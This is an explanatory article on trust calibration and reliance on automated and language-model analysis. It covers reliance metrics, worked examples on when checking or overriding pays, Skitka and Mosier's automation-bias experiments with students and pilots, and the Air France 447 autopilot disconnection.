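# Calibrating trust in machine-generated analysis: overreliance, underreliance and the autopilot comparison

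## What it means to rely on a machine the right amount

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in a machine to how reliable that machine is on the task at hand. The idea comes from research on people who supervised autopilots, ships' navigation systems and automatic factory controls, which usually worked but occasionally failed. Researchers now apply it to software that reads X-rays, estimates a defendant's risk of re-arrest or writes reports. In each setting, people can err by accepting output that is wrong, or by rejecting or redoing output that is right. Reducing one error can increase the other. For example, a warning that makes people more sceptical of everything a machine produces will lead them to accept fewer wrong answers but also to reject more right ones.

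An analyst in a purchasing office might receive a three-page assessment from a language model (software that generates text) concluding that a supplier will deliver on time. She can accept the assessment and pass it on, check it against the contract and the shipping records, or override it and report that the supplier will be late. When she chooses, she does not know whether the assessment is right. Once she decides to accept or reject it, four outcomes are possible.

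| | The analyst accepts the assessment | The analyst rejects, ignores or needlessly redoes it |
|---|---|---|
| **The assessment is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **The assessment is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Reliance here means acting on the machine's output, which is an observable behaviour. Overreliance is accepting the output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting, ignoring or needlessly redoing it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct output and rejecting incorrect output, case by case. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that combines several kinds of data, calls the four possible outcomes correct adherence, detrimental override, detrimental adherence and corrective override. Needless redoing is the easiest form of underreliance to overlook. An analyst who spends a day reproducing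 a correct assessment still ends with the right answer, so an experiment that scores only final answers will not record the lost day.

Automation bias, which can lead to overreliance, is using a machine's cue in place of looking for and weighing other information. Researchers have studied it in students and pilots with a fallible cockpit monitor. It produces omission errors, where the analyst misses a port strike because the assessment did not flag it, and commission errors, where she copies a wrong delivery date although the contract on her desk gives another. Algorithm aversion, which can lead to underreliance, is a preference for human judgement over an algorithm that performs better, often after seeing the algorithm err. The usual reason for keeping a person in the decision is the hope of complementarity, meaning that the person and the machine together do better than either alone.

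### Trust, reliance and two kinds of calibration

Much of this vocabulary comes from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley, which divided the ways people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is when operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation, commonly caused by false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. If a fault occurs on one flight in a thousand and the alarm sounds wrongly on one flight in a hundred, the crew will hear about ten false alarms for every true one. Abuse is when designers and managers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. Giving one analyst forty machine-written assessments a day to sign is abuse in this sense, and it will lead to misuse however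 conscientious she is.

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) added trust to the explanation of how people rely on automation. They cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. They also cite paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so undermined their potential benefit. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or automatic, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, and intentions and circumstances affect whether trust leads to it. An operator may trust a system but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

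Conversely, people accept advice from AI systems they have reservations about, according to earlier findings cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026). In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance correlated with how often they followed the AI's recommendation at r = 0.425, accounting for about 18% of the variation in how often they did so. Participants who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report lower reliance, while those who made more use of the AI's explanations tended to report higher reliance. A survey of how far staff trust a tool is therefore weak evidence of whether they rely on it, and no evidence of whether they do so in the right cases.

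Lee and See distinguish three ways in which trust can fit a machine's capability. Calibration is the overall match between the two, with overtrust when trust exceeds capability and distrust when it falls short. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. A person with poor resolution trusts a machine that often fails about as much as one that is nearly always right. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or only to the system as a whole. An analyst with high specificity might trust the language model's arithmetic but doubt its account of why a shipment was late and everything it writes about last week.

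Machine-learning researchers call a machine's confidence calibrated when it matches the machine's accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Trust calibration concerns the relation between a person and a machine, and either kind of calibration can exist without the other. A reader can ignore well-calibrated confidence figures, and an experienced reader can learn exactly how far to discount a machine that overstates its confidence. Even perfectly calibrated figures may not help a reader find errors. If a machine is right 80% of the time and attaches "80%" to every answer, its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the figures don't show which answers are more likely to be wrong.

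### When a check pays

Most of the time the analyst's practical choice is between accepting the assessment now and checking it first. Let p be the chance that it contains an error that matters, q the chance that the check finds such an error, L the cost of letting the error through, and c the cost of the check. Checking pays when

p × q × L > c.

Suppose that an error in the final report takes 600 minutes to fix, and that a ten-minute check finds 80% of errors. If 5% of assessments contain an error, the average check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 600 = 24 minutes of rework, which is more than the ten minutes it takes. If 1% do, it saves only 4.8 minutes, and the analyst should accept the assessment unchecked. The break-even error rate is the checking time divided by the rework time the check would save if every assessment contained an error, here 10 / (0.8 × 600), or about 2.1%. If an error took ten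 times as long to fix, the break-even rate would be ten times lower, and a check would be well worth making at an error rate of 1%.

The value of p should be estimated for each claim rather than for the machine in general. If four-fifths of the statements in these assessments are figures copied from records, with an error rate of 0.5%, and one-fifth are explanations of causes, with an error rate of 8%, the average error rate is 2.0%. That is just below break-even, so an analyst who knows only the average will check nothing. An analyst who knows both rates will leave the figures alone and check every causal explanation, which saves about 38 minutes for every ten she spends checking. The saving comes from the specificity of her trust, since her overall trust in the machine hasn't changed.

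A cheap check with a low q can be a bad bargain. If rereading the text for plausibility takes two minutes and finds one error in twenty, then at p = 5% it saves a minute and a half, less than it costs. Checks also raise false alarms. If a check wrongly condemns a correct assessment with probability f, and each such mistake costs R minutes of needless work, the condition becomes

p × q × L > c + (1 − p) × f × R.

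With f at 5% and R at 60 minutes, the right-hand side at p = 5% rises from 10 to just under 13 minutes. The check is still worth doing, but the break-even value of p rises from 2.1% to 2.7%.

### When overriding pays

Overriding the machine requires more of the analyst, because she replaces its answer with her own. Suppose the question has two possible answers, on time or late, the machine is right 90% of the time, the analyst is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. Over 200 assessments, the counts would be as follows.

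| | Analyst's own answer right | Analyst's own answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine right** | 135 | 45 |
| **Machine wrong** | 15 | 5 |

The analyst and the machine disagree in 60 of 200 cases (30%), and the machine is right in 45 of those 60 (75%). If the analyst overrides the machine every time they disagree, her final accuracy is her own 75%, and if she never overrides it, her final accuracy is the machine's 90%. If she overrides it in a quarter of disagreements because it is wrong in a quarter of them, but cannot tell which ones, her final accuracy is about 86%.

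Overriding the machine therefore improves her accuracy only if she can recognise beforehand a subset of disagreements in which it is wrong more than half the time. Suppose 20 of the 60 disagreements depend on events too recent for the model's data, and the machine is wrong in 12 of them. Overriding it in only those 20 corrects 12 answers and spoils 8, which raises her accuracy to 92%. If she always knew when to override, she would reach 97.5%, since both are wrong in five cases. Judges, doctors and call screeners who overrule an algorithm are assuming that they can find such a subset.

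The threshold of one half holds only if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. If an unforeseen late delivery does four times as much harm as a false warning of one, overriding "on time" is better once the chance that it is wrong passes one in five. The calculation also assumes that the analyst's errors and the machine's are independent, which is more doubtful, because an analyst and a language model that have read the same press release tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose both are wrong in ten cases instead of five, with their separate accuracies unchanged. The machine is then right in 80% of disagreements, and the share of wrong answers among the cases where they agree rises from 3.6% to 6.7%. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites work in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people scrutinize its reasoning less.

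Together, the two calculations suggest that a disagreement is a better reason to check the machine's answer than to override it. When the machine is wrong in 25% of disagreements, the ten-minute check described above saves an average of 120 minutes. In cases of agreement it saves an average of 17 minutes, so checking is still slightly worthwhile under these assumptions.

### Why agreement does not measure appropriate reliance

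How often analysts follow a machine's recommendations is a nearly worthless measure of whether they rely on it appropriately, though it is the easiest one for an organisation to collect. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and that people follow 66.7% of the time. Their joint accuracy is 100% if they reject only its wrong recommendations, but 33.3% if they reject only correct ones.

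A better measure starts from what the person thought before seeing the advice. Schemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of numbers for this. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates the definitions:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the person's first answer was wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the final answer is right.
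- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the person's first answer was right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the final answer is right.

Two hypothetical analysts, Marta and Piotr, both work through the 200 assessments in the table above and write down an answer before they read the machine's. Each switches to the machine's answer in 40 of the 60 disagreements. All 40 of Marta's switches are to correct answers, while 25 of Piotr's are to correct answers and 15 are to wrong ones.

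| | Marta | Piotr |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agree with the machine | 90% | 90% |
| Disagreements in which the analyst switched | 67% | 67% |
| RAIR | 40 of 45 (89%) | 25 of 45 (56%) |
| RSR | 15 of 15 (100%) | 0 of 15 (0%) |
| Final accuracy | 95% | 80% |

RAIR and RSR leave out cases in which the person's first answer already matched the advice. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju explain in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) that without an initial disagreement, the final answer doesn't clearly show that the person relied on the system. If the analyst and the machine both wrongly expect a delivery to be on time and she reports that it will be, the four-outcome table counts overreliance, while RAIR and RSR exclude the case, since she would have made the same mistake alone. Both measures require a recorded first answer. An analyst who opens the machine's draft before forming a view has none to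 record, and asking her for one changes the work by making her think before she sees the machine's answer. Designers call this cognitive forcing and use it to reduce overreliance, so experiments built this way may understate the overreliance of people who read the draft first.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to the usual definition of overreliance, which counts every wrong recommendation a person accepts. When a person with an AI does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, the person seems to have relied on it too little. Yet researchers who examined such results case by case found that most of the loss came from accepting wrong recommendations, which the usual definition calls overreliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues argue that this definition judges a decision by whether the advice turned out right, when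 the person could only go by how likely it was to be right. In the 200 assessments, an analyst who cannot tell good advice from bad does best to accept all of it, but the definition would count the 20 wrong answers she accepts as overreliance.

Their alternative defines the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the machine when the two disagree. The appropriate level is the one that a perfectly rational decision-maker with the same information would choose to maximise the expected payoff. A person can fall short of that ideal in two ways. Reliance loss comes from following the machine too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases, given how often the person follows it. Both are fractions of the gain that a rational decision-maker could make over the better of person and machine alone. If the information were good enough to tell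 right advice from wrong every time, the ideal here would be 97.5% accuracy at a reliance level of 75%, a gain of 7.5 points over the machine. Marta and Piotr both follow the machine in 67% of disagreements, which lowers the accuracy of each by 2.5 points, a reliance loss of one third. Marta has no other loss, but Piotr loses a further 15 points by choosing the wrong cases, a discrimination loss of 2.0. He would have done better to accept all of the machine's advice.

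Real participants have resembled Piotr more than Marta. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as themselves. Participants followed the AI more often than was optimal, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of their loss came from accepting its answers on the wrong questions, so telling them to trust it less would have recovered almost nothing. In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this that even a perfectly rational decision-maker would have gained little by consulting the human answers, so the set-up could hardly have produced complementarity. The exact size of these losses is uncertain because the main analysis treats the observed data as the true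 distribution, which overstates how well the ideal decision-maker would do. A more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

An overall score can hide the same thing. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But on the trials where the AI was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The paper cautions against reading the gain as a better ability to tell good advice from bad. A general push towards following advice will raise the score wherever the advice is mostly right. No count of outcomes can distinguish an analyst who accepted a correct assessment after weighing it from one who accepted it unread, as *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026)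 observes.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews how widely researchers have adopted the better measures. It covers 22 peer-reviewed experiments, selected from 729 search results, that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Ten used the plain four-outcome reading, ten used RAIR and RSR, and two used a scheme that classifies the technology's influence on the person as beneficial or detrimental. The terms are not yet used consistently, even within the review. Its appendix counts a case as overreliance only if a correct first answer turned wrong after the advice, which is narrower than counting any acceptance of wrong advice.

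The limits of these experiments matter more to an analyst than the disagreement over formulas. In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were lay users or crowd workers, who are paid by the task online, and about a third of the studies simulated the AI. Researchers studied overreliance more than underreliance and mostly measured single encounters, so they could say little about how reliance changes as a person gets to know a system. Nearly all the tasks had a fixed correct answer that the participant could accept or reject. Raees and Papangelis list generative AI among the largest gaps in the research, and its output may have no single correct answer and may be accepted in part. An analyst might keep most of a three-page AI draft but rewrite a paragraph and drop a sentence, and none of the measures above can record that kind of partial reliance.

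### An objection to calibration as the goal

Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that the problem is more basic than measurement. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm coming. A decision tool recommends the left path, correctly identifying it as the shorter one. The hiker follows the advice, finds no trees for shelter, slips on wet ground and suffers a head injury. Because the advice was correct and the hiker accepted it, this counts as appropriate reliance in the four-outcome table. But path length was the wrong thing to ask about, and waiting or turning back might have been better than taking either path.

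Benk and Sokol borrow a distinction from decision theory between small worlds, where someone can list the possible states, options and consequences, and large worlds, where nobody can. They say trust calibration belongs to small worlds because it presupposes that someone can establish whether the output was correct, that the benchmark stays fixed, and that the decision has a fixed frame in which the only open question is whether to follow the advice. But advice can change the goals by which the user judges it. Deciding to follow a machine is also a form of delegation, which is one of several strategies for coping with uncertainty. The purchasing office could instead adopt a standing rule, or place a small order first and see what happens. What the office wants from its suppliers is a broader question than which strategy to use. Benk and Sokol make the same criticism of Guo and colleagues'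 framework, which in their view works only once someone has settled the decision problem.

The paper is a conceptual argument with one invented case, and it does not measure how much real work falls into large worlds. Its claim is also narrower than its title. It accepts that calibration is useful for well-defined problems and does not claim that trust is irrelevant. It also concedes that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's decision a success because the process was sound.

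A single written analysis can contain both small-world and large-world questions. Whether the supplier will deliver by the 30th is a small-world question, because the office will learn the answer on that date and can add the case to the machine's record. Whether the figures, dates and quotations in the assessment are accurate is also a small-world question. Whether the office should go on depending on this supplier is a large-world question, but its answer may appear in the same three pages and in the same even tone. The checking rule requires a value for p, which an analyst can estimate only from cases where somebody eventually found out whether the machine was right.

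## Students and pilots with a fallible cockpit monitor

In laboratory experiments, researchers know how often a machine is wrong because they decide when it will fail. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, ran such experiments in the 1990s. They gave students and commercial pilots automated aids that sometimes missed a problem or recommended the wrong response, and recorded what the participants did. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes five of these studies, all with students.

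### Twelve failures in a hundred events

In the main experiment, 80 undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle on the symbol for their own aircraft, which took most of their attention. They also watched a map, pressing a red or blue button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint of that colour, and checked gauges for readings in the red zone. If a student did not respond to a gauge within ten seconds, the gauge returned to normal and the event counted as missed. The eight flights contained 100 events: 22 waypoints, 56 single-gauge alarms and 22 occasions when three gauges went red together and needed a separate reset button.

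Half of the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events on the screen and recommended a response. It worked correctly on 88 events, gave no prompt on six, and gave a wrong directive on the other six. The experimenters told these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, and that the gauges and the map were always accurate. When the aid conflicted with the gauges or the map, the correct response was to follow the gauges or the map, which were on the same screen.

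| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted events missed, of 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, of 6 | 3.92 | (none given) |
| Correct responses to routine events, of 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses overall, of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not flag (omission errors), while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong directives (commission errors). Of the 39 students in the commission-error analysis, nine followed all six wrong directives and one followed none.

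Even so, the students with the aid scored five points higher overall, because they did much better on the routine events. Published accounts of the experiment gave this less prominence than the errors. The journal version, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), led with the finding that people without automation outperformed those with an imperfect aid. Aviation Today, a trade publication, wrote in March 2000 that the gap "should set off alarm bells". Both were right about the events on which the aid failed, but an airline deciding whether to install such an aid would also need to know about the other 88 events. The two groups rated the task equally difficult, and the students with the aid tracked the circle no better than the others.

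### How often the aid could fail and still be worth having

Skitka's totals allow a rough estimate of the failure rate at which the aid would stop paying. She did not publish this calculation. On the 88 routine events, the aid added 11.18 correct responses, or about 0.13 per event. On the 12 failure events, students with the aid gave 5.64 correct responses and students without it gave 11.83, a loss of about 0.52 per event. If the aid fails on a share x of all events, the gain and the loss are equal when

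(1 − x) × 0.127 = x × 0.516,

which gives x = 0.20. The aid stops paying once it fails on about one event in five, and in the experiment it failed on about one in eight. This assumes that students would check the gauges no more often if the aid failed more often. In practice they would probably become more careful, and the aid would remain useful at a somewhat higher failure rate.

The kind of failure also matters. Each missing prompt reduced the number of correct responses by 0.38, and each wrong directive reduced it by 0.65. The benefits and harms of an aid that failed only by missing events would cancel out at a failure rate of about one in four, compared with about one in six for an aid that failed only by giving wrong directives.

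The estimate is sensitive to how Skitka scored the failure events. Students without the aid scored 11.83 out of 12 on them, though they were right on only 82% of the routine events and could not tell the two apart. On the unprompted events, any response, even a wrong one, counted as noticing the problem. On the wrong-directive events, the totals add up only if students without the aid received full marks, since they had no directive to follow. If they had been right on 82% of all 12 failure events, the loss would fall to 0.35 per event and the break-even rate would rise to about 27%.

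A more serious weakness is that the calculation gives every event the same weight. The aid prevented about 11 mistakes on routine events and caused about six on failure events. If a mistake on a failure event does more than 1.8 times as much harm as one on a routine event, the aid did more harm than good in this experiment, despite the higher total score. In a cockpit, the harm from one mistake can exceed the harm from another by far more than that ratio.

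### Why low trust did not protect the students

The students underrated the aid. It announced 94% of events and 94% of its directives were correct, but on average they estimated these figures at 81% and 82%. In Lee and See's terms, this is distrust. Yet the students relied on the aid too much when it was wrong. They followed about two-thirds of its wrong directives, even though they estimated that nearly one directive in five was wrong and could check one by looking at another part of the screen.

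Students who gave higher estimates of how often the aid issued wrong directives made fewer commission errors (r = −0.44) and fewer omission errors (r = −0.35). Skitka writes the opposite, that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the negative correlations in her table contradict this. Lower trust may therefore have helped a little. But the students gave their estimates after the flights, and those who had been checking the gauges would have noticed more of the aid's mistakes, so the higher estimates could as easily be a result of checking as a cause of it.

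Responsibility was more strongly associated with error than estimated reliability was. Students who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and waypoints tended to make more omission errors (r = 0.44) and more commission errors (r = 0.66). Their agreement accounted for about 44% of the variation in commission errors, although with 39 students the true figure could be much higher or lower.

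### Pilots and the false engine fire

The students had ten minutes of practice and took part for course credit, but Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues also tested professional pilots. The pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. The display that reports engine faults showed a false fire warning. According to Aviation Today, virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand that there were five other indicators of an engine fire.

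On a questionnaire after the flight, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They had not applied this rule in flight. When explaining their decisions, pilots were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. Staff who are asked afterwards whether they checked a machine's output may therefore give a false answer in good faith.

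The false fire warning experiment had no control group of pilots flying without the automated display, so it cannot show how many would have shut down an engine anyway. Other researchers made that comparison and found that 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the engine's condition automatically. The difference is in the same direction as the students' results and about as large. *Aviation Today* also raised the loss of manual flying skill, a separate danger that became prominent after the crash of Air France 447.

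### Not looking, or looking and not believing

A person who follows a wrong directive may not have looked at the gauges, or may have given them too little weight. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with three written scenarios, answered by 200 students in all. In each, a computer and a set of gauges disagreed. The scenarios concerned which of two aircraft engines was on fire, whether a car was overheating, and whether a nuclear reactor was overheating. The students read how often each source was right and chose which to follow, then repeated the choice with different reliabilities. Skitka scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The averages were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04, so the students as a group did not prefer the computer. In the aircraft scenario, they mostly chose whichever source was more reliable.

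Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they do not look at the other evidence. If they looked at it and discounted it, she reasoned, they would have discounted it in the scenarios too. This inference is indirect, because the scenarios showed students the conflicting reading and did not record where anyone looked in the simulator. In later experiments, some people cross-checked incompletely, some saw the contradictory information and discounted it, and some looked at it without taking it in. Making people open the source document would address only incomplete cross-checking.

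The scenarios also showed a preference for action over inaction. In the reactor scenario, students leaned towards the computer when it recommended a shutdown (0.36) and towards the gauges when the gauges called for one (−0.38). In Skitka's simulator studies, the aid's wrong directives generally called for an action while the gauges called for none or for a different one. Some of the 65% may therefore reflect a readiness to act, and an aid that wrongly advised doing nothing might have misled fewer people.

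### The attention account

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, attribute both kinds of error to how people divide their attention. Complacency, in this literature, means monitoring an automated system too little and missing its failures as a result. It appears mainly when people are doing several things at once. Someone who has to manage a joystick and has a monitor that nearly always works will spend less time checking what the monitor covers, because checking seldom turns up anything new. As long as nothing goes wrong, each skipped check makes the next one seem less necessary. Parasuraman and Manzey treat automation bias and complacency as overlapping results of this process and find both in experts as well as novices.

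This explains how the students could distrust the aid and still rely on it. Even if they believed it erred one time in five, the joystick still required just as much of their attention. It also explains why the aided students fell furthest behind the unaided students on events that the unaided students handled almost perfectly. The unaided students had to keep scanning the gauges because nothing else would alert them.

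However, checking less is sometimes the right response. If a machine rarely fails and other tasks are pressing, even the best monitoring schedule will miss an occasional failure, so a missed failure does not prove complacency. To show that someone checked too little, a researcher needs to know how much checking would have been worthwhile. Skitka's experiment comes close to showing this. Students without the aid had the same joystick task and missed only 3% of the unprompted events, so there was time to notice them. But those students also made more mistakes on routine events, which suggests that scanning everything hurt their performance on those events.

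Attention also depends on whether the machine's reliability stays constant. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people do two manual tasks while an automatic system watched for engine faults. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. Participants with the alternating system caught about four-fifths of the faults it missed, while those with the constant system caught about a third. When monitoring the engine was the only task, people caught nearly all the faults the system missed. Constant reliability makes it easier to calibrate trust in a machine, but participants in this study were worse at catching the constant system's errors.

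This makes it hard to apply the students' error rates to a real cockpit. Their aid failed about once every five and a half minutes. A certified warning system may work correctly for months, which makes it far more useful by the break-even calculation but gives its users almost no practice in noticing its failures. That practice seems to matter, because in later experiments an automation failure changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct advice did. The rates of 41% and 65% come from busy students using an aid that failed often. If the attention account is right, people would probably miss rarer failures more often.

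### A second crew member, a prompt and a warning

Skitka's second experiment tested three possible remedies on 144 students, who flew either alone or in pairs. In each pair, one student handled the joystick and buttons, while the other helped watch for events and did multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The aid again failed on six events and gave six wrong directives. Across all conditions, participants averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors.

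Adding a second crew member did not significantly change either kind of error. If each student missed 31% of the unprompted events independently of their partner, both would miss about 10% of them, or about 0.6 omission errors per pair. With 48 pairs and 48 students working alone, the experiment should usually have detected a drop to that level, but it could easily have missed a benefit of half an error. The result is therefore good evidence against treating a second person as an independent check, but only weak evidence that the second person was useless. Two people who share one monitor are likely to be inattentive at the same moments. A parallel study of two-pilot crews at NASA Ames also found automation bias, though it had no solo pilots for comparison.

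Adding "Verify" to every directive also had no significant effect. The word appeared with both right and wrong directives, so it didn't help the students decide which ones to check.

Training had some effect. One group of students heard only that they could verify directives, a second heard that they must, and a third learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

| Training | Commission errors, of 6 |
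|---|---|
| Told that they could verify directives | 3.84 |
| Told that they must verify directives | 3.31 |
| Taught about the two kinds of error and told to verify | 2.59 |

In a study Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, learning about the errors reduced commission errors by a third compared with the usual instructions, while the order to verify had no significant effect by itself. But even the best-trained group followed 43% of the wrong directives, and no form of training reduced omission errors. One likely reason is that users can check a directive when it appears, but nothing signals when to check for a missing prompt. Catching omissions requires a habit of scanning independently of the machine, which a short briefing is unlikely to create. Experiments with chatbots have also found that people accept wrong answers despite warnings.

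*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots. In both, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Among the pilots, however, the researchers' attempts to impose accountability had no significant effect on performance. The difference appeared only between pilots who said they felt accountable and those who did not. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more, in which case requiring everyone to sign off on the result would achieve little.

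A later experiment on choosing job applicants with a decision-support system had similar results. People who learned about the system's errors checked its output more thoroughly, and those who checked more chose better-suited applicants. Reminding people that they were responsible for the decision did not make them check more.

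## Air France 447: when the autopilot hands control back

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when its computers detected that the speed readings disagreed. Unlike the monitoring aid in the cockpit experiments, which gave wrong advice that people followed, the autopilot disconnected, as its designers intended when it could no longer rely on its measurements. Two co-pilots then had to fly by hand at night, close to the limits of what the aircraft could do at that altitude. The aircraft stalled and hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

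### What the autopilot was doing

An autopilot moves an aircraft's control surfaces to hold a height and heading or follow a route the crew has entered. The crew still decides whether to fly around a storm. The autopilot depends on measurements of speed, height and attitude. On the A330, the same computers also run the autothrust, which sets engine power, and the flight director, which displays steering commands as two crossing bars that a pilot can follow by hand. When fewer than two of the aircraft's three sources of air data are valid, the autopilot and autothrust disconnect and stay off until a pilot re-engages them. The flight director's bars also disappear but return automatically once two sources are valid again.

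Another layer of automation keeps working when a pilot flies by hand. The pilot's stick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces according to a set of rules called a control law. A wing stalls when the angle at which it meets the air, called the angle of attack, is too steep, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. Under normal law the A330 cannot stall, even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. If the computers reject the speed readings, they switch to alternate law, which removes this protection and leaves only a stall warning. The warning is a synthetic voice followed by a cricket sound.

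The speed readings come from Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. In some high clouds, ice crystals block the probes faster than the heaters can clear them, and the blockage usually lasts a minute or two. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, gives the example of an A330 at 35,000 feet whose blocked probes reduce its displayed speed from 272 to 97 knots and its displayed altitude by about 300 feet, while its true speed and altitude stay the same.

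### From disconnection to impact

The captain left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot at the controls had 2,936 flying hours, and the co-pilot monitoring him had 6,547. They had talked about the turbulence ahead, turned 12 degrees left, probably to avoid clouds on the weather radar, and reduced speed slightly. At 02:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes.

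| Time after disconnection | The aircraft | The crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 seconds | Rolls right; the stall warning sounds briefly | The pilot flying takes the controls and raises the nose |
| 11 seconds | Is in alternate law and starting to climb | The monitoring pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 seconds | The left speed display recovers, showing a loss of about 50 knots | The monitoring pilot has noticed the climb and asked the other to descend |
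| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds | The pilot flying applies full thrust and raises the nose |
| About 1 minute | All three speed displays agree; the climb peaks near 38,000 feet | The pilot flying keeps raising the nose |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | Is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute | The captain returns |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | Hits the sea | |

The speed displays were wrong for about a minute at most. The crew mainly had to keep the nose and engine power close to suitable cruise settings until then. In alternate law, the A330 practically holds level flight without forward or backward stick input. On this flight, the engines also needed slightly more power. Instead, the pilot flying raised the nose to 11 degrees within seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed until its wings could no longer support it.

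The stall warning then became misleading. Below 60 knots, the computers discard the angle-of-attack readings, because the sensors need enough airflow to measure reliably. During the stall, the measured speeds fell below that limit and the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, which silenced it. By then the angle of attack was around 40 degrees, and the BEA thought only a determined crew with a good understanding of the situation could perhaps have recovered.

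### Why the crew did not recognise the stall

Neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning, and nobody in the cockpit identified the stall. To assess whether another crew would have behaved the same way, BEA compared the flight with 17 earlier events in similar conditions. Crews in those events rarely called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and many thought the stall warning was inconsistent with the situation. BEA concluded that other crews might well have been as surprised, and might also have missed the procedure and failed to react to the first brief warning. It found the pilot's continued nose-up inputs harder to explain. Possible reasons included his concentration on the aircraft's roll, the stress of the moment and his earlier wish to climb out of the cloud.

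The computers had detected the airspeed problem, but the central fault display listed only its consequences, such as the loss of autothrust and the change to alternate law. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have made the pilots fear that they were flying too fast. The pilot flying may also have mistaken the shaking caused by the stall for a sign of excessive speed. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds, so he may not have noticed the stall warning.

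The flight director may also have misled him. Its bars disappeared and returned several times, and when the continuous stall warning began, they indicated a climb. BEA thought it likely that he tried to follow them, but this is a reconstruction because the flight recorder did not store their position. His first pull on the stick may have been an attempt to regain 300 feet of altitude that the display wrongly showed the aircraft had lost.

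The crew therefore probably made both kinds of reliance error within a minute, following false indications and disregarding a correct warning. But the autopilot had not given a wrong instruction. The crew struggled mainly because they had to take over, without notice, a task they had seldom practised. Neither co-pilot had received high-altitude training in flying by hand or in the unreliable-airspeed procedure, according to BEA's *Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009* (2011).

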